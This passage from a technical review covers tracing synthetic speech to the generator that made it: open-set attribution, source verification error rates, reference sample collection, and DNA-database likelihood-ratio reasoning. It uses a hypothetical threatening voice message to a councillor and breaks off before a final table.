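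Some papers call a test open-set merely because the network was not trained on some of the generators. In a test by Falez and colleagues, one network ranked the right source first for 86% of clips from generators in its training data and 62% of clips from the others. Rubio and colleagues tested 64 sources, 43 of them new to the network, and reached an F1 score of 72% with one reference clip per source, 82% with three and 84.5% with five. These figures are useful to investigators who have just discovered a new service and can get only a few samples from it. But every source in both experiments had reference clips, so neither experiment tested whether a network can recognize that a clip comes from none of the sources it has references for.

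### When the source is not on the list

*Anchoring the Unknown* (Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results on that harder problem. The study used the January 2026 release of MLAAD, which had 140 speech models, and kept 20 of them out of training, ten to set the threshold and ten to test it.

Neamtu and colleagues started with a network, trained by other researchers on 4.5 million hours of audio, that turns each clip into 1,024 numbers. They added a single layer on top and gave each known generator a "proxy", a point in the embedding space that represents it. Training moves each clip's embedding toward its own generator's proxy and away from the others. The system then measures the distance from a questioned clip to the nearest proxy. If the distance is above a threshold, the system labels the clip "unknown". Otherwise, it attributes the clip to that proxy's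 generator.

For clips from known sources, the system identified the right source 99.76% of the time. A simple logistic regression on the same 1,024 numbers was right 99.59% of the time, so the proxies contributed very little there. They made a much bigger difference to detecting unknown sources, which Neamtu and colleagues measured with FPR@95. This false-positive rate is the share of clips from known generators that a system wrongly labels unknown when its threshold is set to correctly label 95% of clips from unseen generators as unknown. It was 2.04% for the proxy system, compared with 16.51% for the logistic regression.

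The system would therefore reject about 20 of every 1,000 clips from listed generators and wrongly attribute about 50 of every 1,000 clips from unlisted generators to a listed one. An investigator should worry more about the wrong attributions, whose rate is fixed in advance by the 95% in the measure.

Klein and colleagues used the name FPR95 for the opposite measure. Their 8.3% is the share of clips from unseen systems that their best network accepted as known, at a threshold that accepted 95% of clips from known systems. Neamtu and colleagues compare that 8.3% with their own 3.36% on the same release of MLAAD and report a 60% reduction, but the two percentages measure different errors, and neither error fell by 60%. The proxy system is probably still better, since at these settings it rejects fewer known clips (3.36% against 5%) and accepts fewer unknown ones (5% against 8.3%).

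The 99.76% accuracy and 2.04% FPR@95 also depend on what counts as a source. Neamtu and colleagues merged versions of the same model into one class, which left 110 known classes. With the versions kept separate, accuracy was 98.23% and FPR@95 was 9.59%. Merging makes it easier to name the source because the system no longer has to tell versions of the same model apart. It probably also makes unknown sources easier to detect, because an unseen model can no longer be another version of a known one, as a private fine-tune of Corvid would be.

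Klein and colleagues' 2025 results suggest how hard such cases are. Six of their 43 unseen systems were trained on the same single-speaker recordings as a known system. The network classified 48.5% of clips from those six as known, compared with 1.7% for the other 37. None of the remedies they tried made a noticeable difference for the six.

### Naming components in place of whole systems

A speech generator usually has an acoustic model, which turns text into a description of the sound, and a vocoder, which turns the description into a waveform. Developers reuse both. If a new generator, Corvid 3, were released with a familiar vocoder, a search for whole systems could at best rule out every known system, but a search for components might still identify the vocoder.

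*Source Tracing of Audio Deepfake Systems* (Klein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks could identify the components of 52 speech generators from MLAAD. The best network had an F1 score of 93% for the vocoder and 82% for the acoustic model. It misclassified the acoustic model FastPitch as a version of Tacotron 2 in 38% of cases, and GlowTTS as VITS in 36%. Each pair had many voices in common in the test clips, so shared voices seem to cause errors in component searches too.

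In Pham and colleagues' system, seven networks each estimate one property of the generator, such as its vocoder or the part that sets the duration of sounds. All seven were over 99% accurate. The final layer follows a table of the components used by each of the 17 generators, so an examiner can see which components led to the answer. This makes the answer easier to check than a name alone, but the table must be complete, and few commercial developers publish a list of their components.

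Falez and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested three networks on 20 generators. The most accurate network identified the whole system correctly for 75% of clips, the acoustic model for 71% and the vocoder for 64%. Inferring the system from its components was less accurate than identifying it directly, at 69%. They suspect that wrong component labels in their training data explain some of this, and they note that researchers have no agreed list of components. They also found vocoders harder to identify than acoustic models, the reverse of the 2024 result.

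Rubio and colleagues instead divide a source into its architecture, its training data and everything else about its training, and their embedding has a separate part for each. This raised the F1 score on generators new to the network from 75% to 81%, but the gain was small when both the architecture and the training data were new.

Component searches seem most useful as a fallback after a result of "none of these". Even then, they may not rule out many generators. All four architectures in Pîrlogeanu and colleagues' experiment used some form of the HiFi-GAN vocoder, so finding it in the councillor's message would leave many candidates.

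### Images and text

Researchers identify image generators in much the same way, and they are also better at identifying a generator's family than its version. The two-stage method *DNA* has a "none of these" option for families but not for versions. Speech researchers have had less success with fine-tuned models than *CSF* had with images, but the comparison is unfair because their systems had to judge single clips and could not prompt the suspect model.

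In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell apart text from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the signal was in the choice of words, and some of it survived when another model rewrote, translated or summarised the text.

That result comes from a closed set of five models from rival companies, with no two from the same model family. A text from a sixth model would have been wrongly attributed to one of the five.

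We can't use the accuracy figures to work out which medium is easiest, since picking one of five candidates is a different task from picking one of 110. Forwarding a message leaves the text intact, whereas apps often compress sound and pictures again. But anyone can reword a text, and a short one holds little information. At 10-millisecond steps, the councillor's 30-second clip gives about 3,000 rows of sound measurements, while a transcript would have perhaps 75 words. A shortlist for a text that short should probably be longer than one for a recording, and "can't tell" should be a common answer.

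### How the list fails

If the true source is missing, a closed-set search returns the nearest candidate without warning. Even a system with an "unknown" option may do the same. Di Pierno, Allegra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Audio Deepfake Attribution and Model Recognition*, built a classifier that assigns a clip to one of three collections of synthetic speech or rejects it. It was 96% accurate on clips from those three, but when they gave it 20,000 clips from a fourth collection, it rejected only 29% and assigned 64% to the most similar of the three.

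Di Pierno and colleagues consider this reasonable because the two collections are so similar, and they call the rejection mechanism effective. For an investigator it's a poor result, because about seven clips in ten got a wrong name. Sometimes the scores reveal that the source is missing, because the best one is barely above the threshold or several unrelated generators score almost equally. A more dependable check is to remove each listed generator in turn, run its clips through the search, and see which names come up instead. If clips from many of the removed generators are matched to Corvid, Corvid at the top of a list is a weak lead.

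An out-of-date list is harder to notice, because the system still does well on its old test clips. MLAAD grew from 21 models in January 2024 to 140 in January 2026 and 205 in September 2026. A search built on the January 2026 release, which Neamtu and colleagues used, would have been 65 models behind within eight months, even if MLAAD were complete.

Models already on the list also change. Pîrlogeanu and colleagues fine-tuned their four architectures on 500 clips of a new speaker, then searched using only samples from the original models as references. The F1 score for identifying the architecture fell from 0.98 to 0.66 with one pretrained network and from 0.98 to 0.36 with another. The search often attributed Grad-TTS clips to Matcha-TTS, a different architecture, so an outdated list can produce the wrong family as well as the wrong version. When they added samples from the fine-tuned models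 to the references, the score rose to 0.99. Investigators can detect when a list is outdated by regularly generating new clips from current services and checking whether recall has dropped.

Compression and other processing can hide a generator's traces or add new ones. In Klein and colleagues' 2024 tests on ASVspoof 2019, 882 of the best network's 896 errors in identifying the vocoder came from one system. Its developers had added a filter after a traditional vocoder, and the network classified the output as coming from a neural vocoder. When Pîrlogeanu and colleagues changed only the vocoder, the architecture score dropped to between 0.55 and 0.63.

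This failure may lower the scores of every candidate, so that clips from listed generators get "none of these", or it may cause clips from many generators to be attributed to the same one. Investigators can check for both problems by sending known samples through the app that carried the message and then running the search on them. Published error rates are little help here. In 2025, Klein and colleagues added compression and echo to their training clips, which slightly improved the rejection of unseen systems, but they tested on ordinary MLAAD files. Neamtu and colleagues leave real-world conditions to future work.

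Finally, the clip may be a genuine recording. Most source-tracing systems assume that the speech is already known to be synthetic. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural Codec Source Tracing* that systems which handled unseen generators well were still unreliable on unseen real speech. When Di Pierno and colleagues mixed 6,000 real recordings with 15,000 synthetic clips, their first classifier's error rate was 27%, compared with 4% on synthetic clips alone, which suggests that it named a synthetic source for many real voices. If the man threatening the councillor had used his own voice, the investigators could still get a ranked list with Corvid 2.1 at the top.

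## Testing a shortlisted generator

Suppose the search returned three generators for the councillor's message, with Corvid 2.1 and Corvid 2.0 almost level at the top and Heron well behind. The investigators now test each generator separately to see whether it made the clip. Researchers call this source verification and borrowed its design from speaker verification. The candidate generator replaces the named speaker, and samples known to come from it, called the reference set, replace the speaker's recordings.

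### Five reference clips

Negroni, Salvi and colleagues set out the basic procedure in *Source Verification for Speech Deepfakes* (2025). They trained a network to identify which of 41 generators from the MLAAD collection had made a clip, then used it to produce embeddings, as with x-vectors for voices. To test a candidate from outside the 41, they computed embeddings for the questioned clip and for five reference clips from the candidate. They then took the highest cosine similarity between the questioned clip and any of the references and compared it with a threshold.

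Keeping the highest value makes sense if a generator's output varies, because the clip has to resemble only one of the references. But it gives a wrong candidate five chances to look similar, so investigators who add more references need to set the threshold again.

The best of four networks had an equal error rate of 4.8% on MLAAD, 8.7% on TIMIT-TTS (a collection from 12 speech generators) and 25.5% on ASVspoof 2019. Its training data included none of the test generators from any of the three collections, so unfamiliar generators alone can't explain the gap. Negroni and colleagues suggest that the MLAAD test clips had been processed much like the training clips. ASVspoof also includes voice conversion, which makes one person's recorded speech sound like another person's, and the training data had no examples of that. A clip from a real case is unlikely to have been processed like MLAAD,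 so the error rate in casework is probably higher than 4.8%.

They also tested whether the network was recognising speakers. They trained one version on ten generators that all used the same woman's voice, and another on ten generators with many voices. On 16 new generators with many voices, the many-voice version had a lower error rate (18.6% against 28.2%). On generators that all imitated one woman, it had a higher one (31.6% against 28.0%), which suggests that it had partly relied on differences between speakers. However, the single-voice version had been trained on that same woman's voice, which may explain some of the reversal.

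The training language mattered less than one might expect. A network trained on English generators had an error rate of 18.2% on new English ones, and a network trained on other languages had 21.0%. On Chinese speech the second network did better, with 13.4% against 19.7%. Both did far better on MLAAD's non-English generators (4.5% and 3.0%) than on its English ones. Negroni and colleagues suspect this is because some generators appeared in both training and testing, in different languages. If the test generators also differed from one another in language, the networks may have been distinguishing languages rather than generators.

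Processing did more damage. The table gives the best network's equal error rates after several common treatments.

| Treatment of the clips | MLAAD | TIMIT-TTS | ASVspoof 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 8.7% | 25.5% |
| MP3 compression | 15.0% | 15.4% | 39.7% |
| Added noise | 19.0% | 19.8% | 36.7% |
| Simulated phone microphones | 19.2% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Speech enhancement | 37.6% | 52.4% | 31.8% |

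Speech enhancement software, which makes a noisy voice clearer, probably removes the faint traces that the network relies on. On TIMIT-TTS, it left the network no better than chance. Investigators often enhance a recording to make out the words, so they should run the source test on the original file. They should also consider that the sender may have enhanced the clip first.

### One reference, or many

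The "forensic similarity" system that Negroni and colleagues published in 2026 needs only one reference clip. The same network turns the questioned clip and the reference into embeddings. A small second network, trained on pairs labelled "same generator" or "different generators", then scores the pair. The score can depend on the order of the clips, so the system averages the scores from both orders.

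The equal error rates were 10.5% on MLAAD, 31.1% on TIMIT-TTS and 25.6% on ASVspoof 2019. Replacing the second network with plain cosine similarity raised them to 18.6%, 33.0% and 28.6%. The second network helped a lot on MLAAD, the familiar collection, but only a little on the other two.

The older five-reference system did better on MLAAD and TIMIT-TTS, though it used a different network. Extra references seem to help. When Firc and colleagues rebuilt the older design in 2026, its error rate on MLAAD fell from 8.0% with one reference to 5.5% with five.

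In a separate test on ASVspoof 2019, shortening the clips from four seconds to half a second raised the forensic similarity system's error rate from 14.5% to 24.9%. The councillor's 30-second message could be split into seven four-second clips, and it would be sensible to test them all. But the clips share a voice, a phone and any other features that could cause a false match, so seven matches would not be seven independent confirmations.

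Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen (2025), in *Advancing Zero-Shot Open-Set Speech Deepfake Source Tracing*, asked whether a system should also train on the reference clips. For their zero-shot version, which doesn't, they trained a network on nine other generators, averaged the embeddings of each candidate's reference clips into a "fingerprint", and compared the questioned clip with each fingerprint by cosine similarity. For the few-shot version, they trained a small classifier on reference clips from all five candidates.

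| Source of the wrong clips | Zero-shot error rate | Few-shot error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Another of the five candidates | 29.9% | 13.1% |
| One of five generators with no references | 16.4% | 21.6% |

Training on the candidates made the system better at telling them apart but worse at rejecting unlisted generators. Investigators could reasonably use the few-shot version to choose between Corvid and Heron, and the zero-shot version to check whether the clip resembles the chosen generator at all. Strangely, the zero-shot version rejected unlisted generators more easily than listed ones. There were only five of each, so this may just reflect which generators ended up in which group.

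*VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026) reports the most recent results. It trains a language model that accepts audio to answer whether two recordings share a source. The score is the log-probability of the "same" answer minus that of the "different" answer. Six general-purpose audio models did no better than chance on this task, which suggests that the specialised training is necessary.

Xiao and Dang trained two versions of the same model on different amounts of data. VeriSpoof-Plus, the version with more data, had an equal error rate of 6.2% for new generators with a familiar architecture and 15.0% for those with a new one. VeriSpoof-Base, trained on about a tenth as many recordings from fewer generators, had rates of 13.8% and 20.3%. A broader training set therefore seems to help even with generators outside it. But the error rate of VeriSpoof-Plus was still 23–30% on copies with noise, echo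 or compression. This matters for the councillor's message, which reached her through a messaging app that may have compressed it.

### Training methods from biometrics

Some of the systems above learned their embeddings through ordinary classification, by learning to name generators, while others learned from pairs, a method that has worked well for recognising faces and speakers. In 2026 Firc and colleagues compared the two methods using the same pretrained network, the same data and the same number of passes through the data.

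Classification training gave an equal error rate of 8.61% on MLAAD, compared with 12–15% for pairwise training. The pairwise systems still had higher error rates when the researchers picked especially instructive pairs, such as closely related generators or different generators using the same voice.

Pairwise training pushed the average scores of matching and non-matching pairs further apart, as intended. But it also spread the scores out, so more non-matching pairs scored very high. It concentrated most of the variation between embeddings into about 13 directions, compared with about 121 for classification. The smaller number of directions alone doesn't explain the difference, because a classification system restricted to ten directions had an error rate of only 7.05%.

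Methods from speaker recognition can transfer. *Synthetic Speech Source Tracing using Metric Learning* (Koutsianos, Zacharopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports good results on MLAAD with a design inspired by speaker recognition. According to a later paper by Xuan and colleagues, the most successful method in that study trained the network to assign each clip to the right generator by a clear margin. This is a stricter form of classification, so the two findings are compatible.

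### When false matches must be rare

MLAAD may make the task too easy, since a network can tell generators apart by differences in voices or recording habits. *STOPA* (Firc, Chhibber and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset that removes some of these clues. It has about 700,000 clips from 13 generators, which combine eight acoustic models with six vocoders, all trained on the same collection of speakers. The researchers also trimmed silences and evened out the volume.

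The test is modelled on the speaker recognition evaluations run by NIST, the US standards agency. Each trial compares one clip with one candidate, and the system may not use samples from any other candidate to decide. In the first trials, equal error rates were between 35% and 50%, where guessing would give 50%.

In Firc and colleagues' 2026 comparison, every system had an error rate of about 28–32% on STOPA, however it had been trained. Xiao and Dang later reached 13.6%, but their training data included STOPA's training set. Although the generators in the test were new to their system, the speakers' accents and the processing were probably familiar. The 28–32% range is a better indication of the error rate for clips from a wholly unfamiliar collection.

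At an equal error rate of 30%, the system accepts three in ten wrong candidates. A platform might tolerate this when deciding which clips to examine further, but it would not justify accusing anyone. Investigators would need to raise the threshold until false matches became rare, and they can't tell from the equal error rate how many true matches would remain.

Firc and colleagues therefore also measured the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On STOPA it was about 1%. If Corvid had made 1,000 such clips, the test would confirm about ten of them. One in 1,000 comparisons with the wrong generator would also pass. The strength of a match at this threshold as evidence depends partly on how the investigators found the candidate, but the absence of a match is almost no evidence that the clip came from elsewhere, because a clip from Corvid would nearly always fail too.

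On MLAAD, the classification systems found 19–27% of true matches at the same false-positive rate, and the pairwise systems found 9–11%. These figures varied a good deal between training runs. The equal error rate can be misleading. On STOPA, the system with the best equal error rate (27.7%) found 0.6% of true matches at the strict threshold, while a system with a worse one (30.8%) found 1.2%.

The 0.1% false-positive rate at the strict threshold is an average over all the wrong generators. On MLAAD, many of the false matches came from a few pairs of generators, mostly versions of the speech model Bark. So the rate for Corvid 2.0 clips tested against Corvid 2.1 could be many times higher than 0.1%.

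### Sibling models and shared voices

To see how hard siblings are, Firc and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of several pairs of generators.

| Pair | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| VITS and VITS-Neon, trained on the same voice | 50% |
| Parler Large and Parler Mini | 49% |
| Bark and Bark-Small | 39% |
| Bark-Small and Multi-Dataset-Bark | 2% |
| MMS German and MMS Hungarian | under 1% |

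The generators in the first three pairs shared an architecture and training data. Bark-Small and Multi-Dataset-Bark shared an architecture but not training data, and the classifier separated them easily. It had apparently learned to recognise voices or recording conditions from the training data more than anything about the model. In the last pair, the language alone may have been enough to tell the generators apart. If Corvid 2.1 is a larger Corvid 2.0 trained on the same recordings, the investigators may be unable to distinguish the two. They would have a better chance if Corvid 2.1 was trained on new data.

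Another result suggests that siblings can sometimes be told apart. When Neamtu and colleagues merged versions of the same model, the number of classes fell by ten and accuracy rose by 1.53 percentage points, so the merger involved between 11 and 20 of the 120 known systems. If each system had about the same number of clips, roughly 9–17% of the clips from these systems had been misattributed to a sibling before the merger. That error rate is high, but far lower than guessing between two siblings would produce. Firc and colleagues blame their pretrained network for the pairs they couldn't separate, and Neamtu and colleagues used a different one.

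The evidence that pairwise training makes sibling generators harder to tell apart is mixed. Firc and colleagues argue that it does, and point out that one pairwise system confused Bark with Multi-Dataset-Bark 1,269 times, compared with 480 for classification. But in the same table of errors, the pairwise system confused Bark-Small with Multi-Dataset-Bark 113 times, compared with 549 for classification.

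Xiao and Dang tested a related problem with pairs of different generators that had the same type of architecture, acoustic model and vocoder, so the right answer was always "different". After writing out its reasoning, VeriSpoof-Plus was right 75% of the time. VeriSpoof-Base was right 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A shared list of components is weak evidence that two clips have the same source, and it can evidently mislead a system.

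The speaker's voice is the other main confounder. *TADA* (Stan, Combei and colleagues, 2025) reports the drop in accuracy that Firc and colleagues cite, which occurred when every clip had the same speaker. Its method needs no training on the generators, because it takes embeddings from an existing speech network and labels a clip according to the most similar known clips. The F1 score was still 0.74 with a single speaker, so plenty of information about the generator remained.

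Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Speaker Traits for Deepfake Source Verification*, measured the overlap between generator recognition and speaker recognition. They used a network trained to recognise generators to judge whether two clips had the same speaker. Its equal error rate was 15.3%; it would have been near 50% if the network had ignored voices. A network trained to recognise speakers also had some success with generators, with an equal error rate of 29.4%.

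They then tested pairs of clips from unseen generators. An ordinary network had an error rate of 7.2% when the two clips in each pair had similar voices and 9.8% when they had different ones. The best remedy combined a penalty for embeddings that resembled the speaker's with a new way of measuring distance between embeddings, and it cut the error rates to 4.1% and 7.1%. The new distance measure alone gave 4.5% and 7.5%, so the penalty contributed little. The improved system still made more errors when the voices differed, but investigators can avoid much of that difficulty by choosing reference clips with voices similar to the one in the questioned clip.

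### Collecting the reference samples

Researchers have no agreed standard for reference samples, but these experiments suggest how the investigators of the councillor's message should go about it.

They should begin with the version of Corvid that was available when she received the message, and record the date and settings of every sample. If they can't get that version, several neighbouring ones are the best substitute. Pîrlogeanu and colleagues tried to recognise the architecture behind clips from different stages of a model's training. Using only the developers' official release as a reference, they got F1 scores of 0.86 with one pretrained network and 0.92 with another. Adding three versions from different points in training raised the scores to 0.95 and 0.97.

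Adding nine extra versions did not help with models fine-tuned on a new speaker, and the F1 scores fell slightly, to 0.34 and 0.64. If the investigators suspect a private fine-tune, they will probably have to fine-tune Corvid on a similar voice themselves and add the result as another candidate.

Every candidate should then speak the words of the threat, in the same language and as nearly as possible in the same voice. Using the same words keeps the wording from favouring any candidate, which matters mainly for telling versions apart. When one of Pîrlogeanu and colleagues' tests allowed a sentence to appear both among one version's references and in a questioned clip from another version, the F1 score for the exact version fell from 0.52 to 0.43 with one network and from 0.45 to 0.37 with the other. The score for the architecture hardly changed.

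To reproduce the voice, the investigators can give every candidate generator the same recording to clone. If the message imitates a real person, they should use a genuine recording of that person. Cloning the voice from the message itself, even when the speaker is unknown, might carry traces of the original generator into all the references and wrongly make every candidate look like the source.

The investigators should also send all the samples, including the rivals', through the app that carried the message, ideally with the same type of phone at each end. They should cut the samples to the same length as the pieces of the message they are testing.

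Finally, the investigators need controls, which should include Corvid 2.0, any other siblings they can obtain, Heron, and some generators that were never on the shortlist. They should set aside some samples from each generator and test each one against Corvid 2.1 as if it were the questioned clip. If clips from 2.0 pass about as often as clips from 2.1, a match supports attribution to the Corvid family but not to version 2.1, however high the score.

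Investigators need many control clips to claim a low false-positive rate. If none of n independent clips passes, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. With no false matches in 1,000 clips from Corvid 2.0, they could say only that the rate for that sibling is probably below 0.3%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 clips with no false matches, and more if the clips are too similar to count as independent.

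## Weighing a match that was found by searching

Suppose the investigators tracing the councillor's message test 200 generators instead of three, and only Corvid 2.1 passes. Some would call this weak evidence, because at least one of 200 generators was likely to pass by chance, while others would call it strong, because the other 199 failed. Forensic statisticians spent years debating the same question about DNA database searches, and most of what they learned applies to generators.

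### The DNA database dispute

If the police already suspect a man and his DNA matches a stain from the crime scene, the usual likelihood ratio is 1/p, where p is the probability that an unrelated person would match. If one person in a million has the profile, the ratio is a million. The dispute was about a man nobody suspected until the police searched a database of n people and found that only he matched the stain.

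*Statistical Issues*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's 1996 report on DNA evidence, compares searching DNA profiles for a match to tossing coins repeatedly. If someone tosses 20 coins once and they all come up heads, which has a chance of about one in a million with fair coins, the coins are probably biased. But anyone who repeats the experiment often enough will eventually get 20 heads from fair coins. The chapter therefore supports multiplying the match probability by the number of profiles searched. With a match probability of one in a million and 1,000 profiles, the chance of at least one coincidental match is about one in 1,000. The Council's 1992 report had recommended finding the suspect with one set of DNA markers and calculating the strength of the match from a different set. The 1996 chapter notes that a small sample may not contain enough DNA for both.

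Stockmarr reached the same discount in 1999 with a different argument. *The DNA database search controversy revisited* (Storvik and Egeland, 2006) summarises it. He objected that the police could not have formulated the proposition "this man left the stain" until the search had picked him out. He preferred a proposition they could have written down in advance, that the person who left the stain is somewhere in the database. If exactly one profile matches, the likelihood ratio for that proposition is 1/(np). In the example with 1,000 profiles, it is 1,000 instead of a million.

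Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, had argued the opposite. A court tries one man, not a database, and the DNA evidence is that he matches and that the other people in the database don't. Each of those people was a possible source whom the search has eliminated, so the evidence against him is slightly stronger than if the police had tested him alone. If N people could have left the stain and all are equally likely, the likelihood ratio is

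LR = (N − 1)/(N − n) × 1/p

If a database held everyone on earth and exactly one person matched, that person would have to be the source, laboratory errors aside. Yet discounting the match because the search was certain to find one would make the evidence worthless. The discount would also help a defence lawyer, who could demand a database search after an ordinary match and then argue that the failure to find anyone else had weakened the case.

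Balding (2010) also answered the coin analogy in *Interpretation of DNA Evidence*, a talk to speaker recognition researchers. Repeating the tosses makes 20 heads more likely to occur eventually, but nobody has tested the matching person repeatedly. The analogy also fails because exactly one of the possible sources is the true one, whereas all the coins could be fair.

### Two ratios with the same answer

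Meester and Sjerps (2003), in *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy*, argued that likelihood ratios were the source of the disagreement, and that looking at the posterior odds helps to resolve it. The two sides were calculating ratios for different propositions, which also have different prior odds. Suppose the database of 1,000 people belongs to a city of a million, and everyone in the city is equally likely to have left the stain.

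| Proposition | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The matching man left the stain | 1 to 999,999 | 1,001,000 | About 1 to 1 |
| Someone in the database left the stain | 1 to 999 | 1,000 | About 1 to 1 |

One ratio is a thousand times larger than the other, but both lead to a probability of about 50%. Combining the ratio from one row with the prior odds from the other would be a mistake. For example, a court that applied the ratio of 1,000 to the prior odds for this particular man would conclude that he was almost certainly not the source.

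Meester and Sjerps made their case with a similar puzzle, which Sjerps (2008) also describes in *Forensic Statistics*. Two perpetrators leave one bloodstain each, and a suspect matches stain A, which has a profile found in one person in a million. The likelihood ratio is about a million for the proposition that he left stain A, but about half a million for the proposition that he was one of the two perpetrators, because he could equally well have left the other stain. His prior odds of being one of the two perpetrators are twice his prior odds of having left stain A, so the posterior odds are the same for both propositions.

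This solution is awkward for examiners, who are supposed to leave prior odds to the court. Slooten and Meester (2012) show in *Forensic identification* that some likelihood ratios depend on prior probabilities, so the expert cannot always separate the two. *DNA database matches* (2020) treats the mathematics as settled and recommends choosing between 1/p and 1/(np) based on the question that prompted the search and on which ratio is closer to the posterior odds.

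According to Storvik and Egeland, most scientists in the field preferred Balding and Donnelly's ratio by 2006. But a larger ratio does not make a stronger case. Balding and Donnelly stress that there may be no other evidence against a man whom the police found only by searching, so the overall case may be much weaker than one that began with a suspect.

### Two hundred candidates

A list of generators may include most of the plausible sources, while a DNA database usually covers a small part of the population. But tests that match content to a generator make far more mistakes than DNA tests, where chance matches are rare.

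Suppose the investigators think there is an 80% chance that the source is among their 200 candidates. They have no reason to favour any of them, so each starts with a probability of 0.4%, and "none of these" has 20%. The test accepts the right generator 90% of the time and a wrong one 1% of the time. With about 200 wrong candidates, they should expect about two false acceptances per clip. Even if the source is missing from the list, the chance that at least one candidate passes is 87%. (A provider that compares a watermark with the codes of all its users has the same problem on a larger scale.)

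Suppose first that the investigators know only that Corvid 2.1 passed. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.01 = 90. The prior odds are 0.4 to 99.6, so the posterior odds are 36 to 99.6, a probability of about 27%. Over 1,000 such cases, the test would accept the right generator 720 times and a wrong one about 1,990 times.

Now suppose the investigators have tested the other 199 candidates and rejected them all. Each rejection is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1. To combine the results, they multiply each possible source's prior probability by its likelihood ratio, then rescale the products to add up to 100%. "None of these" has no test of its own, so its ratio is 1.

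| Possible source | Prior probability | Likelihood ratio | Product | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvid 2.1, which passed | 0.4% | 90 | 0.360 | 56% |
| One of the 199 rejected candidates | 79.6% | 0.101 | 0.080 | 13% |
| None of these | 20% | 1 | 0.200 | 31% |

The rejections have doubled the probability that Corvid 2.1 made the clip. The likelihood ratio for Corvid 2.1 against all the alternatives together has risen from 90 to about 320. This is Balding and Donnelly's effect, which is no longer slight because the rejected candidates held most of the prior probability.

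*Forensic Identification* (2012), a paper on database searches, shows that when all the candidates are equally likely, the results favour Stockmarr's proposition, that the source is on the list, only if the candidates' average likelihood ratio is above 1. Here, one ratio of 90 and 199 ratios of about 0.1 average 0.55. The search has therefore lowered the probability that the source is on the list from 80% to 69%, while making Corvid 2.1 about 140 times as probable as before. The two changes are consistent, because a list that contained the source would more often have produced two or three acceptances.

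The DNA calculations assume that the test never misses the true source, so once there is a single match, "someone in the database left the stain" and "the matching man left the stain" become equivalent. The test used here misses the true source 10% of the time. With 199 rejected candidates, those misses account for the 13% in the table.

Error rates also depend on which searches the investigators count. In 1,000 searches like this one, about 173 would end with exactly one acceptance, which would be right in 97 cases and wrong in 76. The investigators could therefore report an error rate of 7.6% if they count all searches, or 44% if they count only those that end with a single acceptance. Storvik and Egeland make the same distinction for DNA and argue that the second kind of figure is more natural, because a case goes to trial only when there is somebody to accuse.

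### What the match does not say

The test accepts only 1% of wrong generators, so if Corvid 2.1 did not make the clip, the chance of an acceptance was 1%. Given the acceptance, the probability that Corvid 2.1 is not the source is 73% if only one result is known, or 44% if all the results are. A prosecutor who concluded from the 1% figure that there is a 99% chance Corvid 2.1 made the clip would be committing the prosecutor's fallacy.

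The best-known example is People v. Collins, a California robbery case. A couple matched eyewitness descriptions of the robbers, and the prosecution estimated that only one couple in 12 million would match them. The prosecutor suggested to the jury that this figure bore directly on whether the couple were innocent, and the jury convicted them. A higher court overturned the verdict in 1968, mainly because the statistics were faulty.

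The defence can make the opposite mistake by arguing that, if 100 people in a city share a DNA profile, the suspect has only a 1% chance of being the source. His chance is usually higher, because other evidence points to him and not to the other 99. The National Academies call this the defendant's fallacy, but note that the reasoning may be sound when the police found the suspect by searching. In the generator example, a defence expert could fairly say that right and wrong acceptances would occur in a ratio of about 0.7 to 2, which gives the 27%. The expert would be wrong to stop there if the investigators had also rejected the other 199 candidates, or had other evidence about which generator was used.

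Equal shares are an assumption, and probably a poor one. Suppose Corvid 2.1 is a popular service with a prior probability of 20%, and the other candidates share the remaining 60%. If it is the only candidate that passes, its probability rises to about 99%. If it is instead an obscure model with a prior probability of 0.01%, the same results raise its probability to only 3%. If the investigators don't know the market shares well enough to choose one prior, they can give the answer for a range of priors, as the National Academies recommend for DNA.

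Other evidence carries the same weight whether it turns up before or after the search. Balding and Donnelly compare two cases. In the first, an eyewitness gives weak evidence against a suspect, and a DNA test then finds a match. In the second, the police find the suspect through a DNA database, and the same eyewitness then comes forward. The jury hears the same two pieces of evidence in both cases and should reach the same conclusion. But investigators who already have a name may look harder for anything that supports it, so they should say how many leads they followed without success.

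### Siblings and other shared errors

The 56% depends on errors being independent, meaning that for a given true source, whether the clip passes as one generator doesn't affect its chances of passing as another. Sibling models break this assumption, much as relatives do in DNA cases. In Balding's illustration, a man's brother has a one in 100 chance of sharing his profile, and an unrelated man has a one in a million chance. If everyone is otherwise equally likely to be the source, one untested brother creates as much doubt as 10,000 untested unrelated men.

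Suppose the list omits a private fine-tune of Corvid 2.1, which the investigators might not know exists. If they considered it as likely as any listed candidate, at 0.4%, and its clips passed the test for Corvid 2.1 half the time, its likelihood ratio would be 0.50/0.01 = 50. Adding it to the calculation would lower the probability for Corvid 2.1 from 56% to 43% and give the fine-tune 24%.

Closely related generators on the shortlist can make the evidence for their family look stronger than it is. Suppose the tests for Corvid 2.0 and Corvid 2.1 each wrongly accept 1 in 100 clips from unrelated generators. If the errors are independent, only 1 in 10,000 such clips will pass both tests, but if both tests always accept the same wrong clips, 1 in 100 will. Investigators should count the two acceptances as one unless they have measured how often such clips pass both.

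The recording can also cause shared errors. If compression has removed the traces that the test relies on, all 199 rivals may fail for that reason, and their failures are then almost no evidence of who made the clip.

### Likelihood ratios from published error rates

The 90% and 1% in the example are generous. In Firc and colleagues' comparison of training methods, the baseline system accepted the right generator 19.29% of the time on familiar data and 1.18% of the time on unfamiliar data, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Dividing these rates by 0.1% gives likelihood ratios of about 193 and 12. The table applies these figures to the search of 200 candidates, with the same priors as before.

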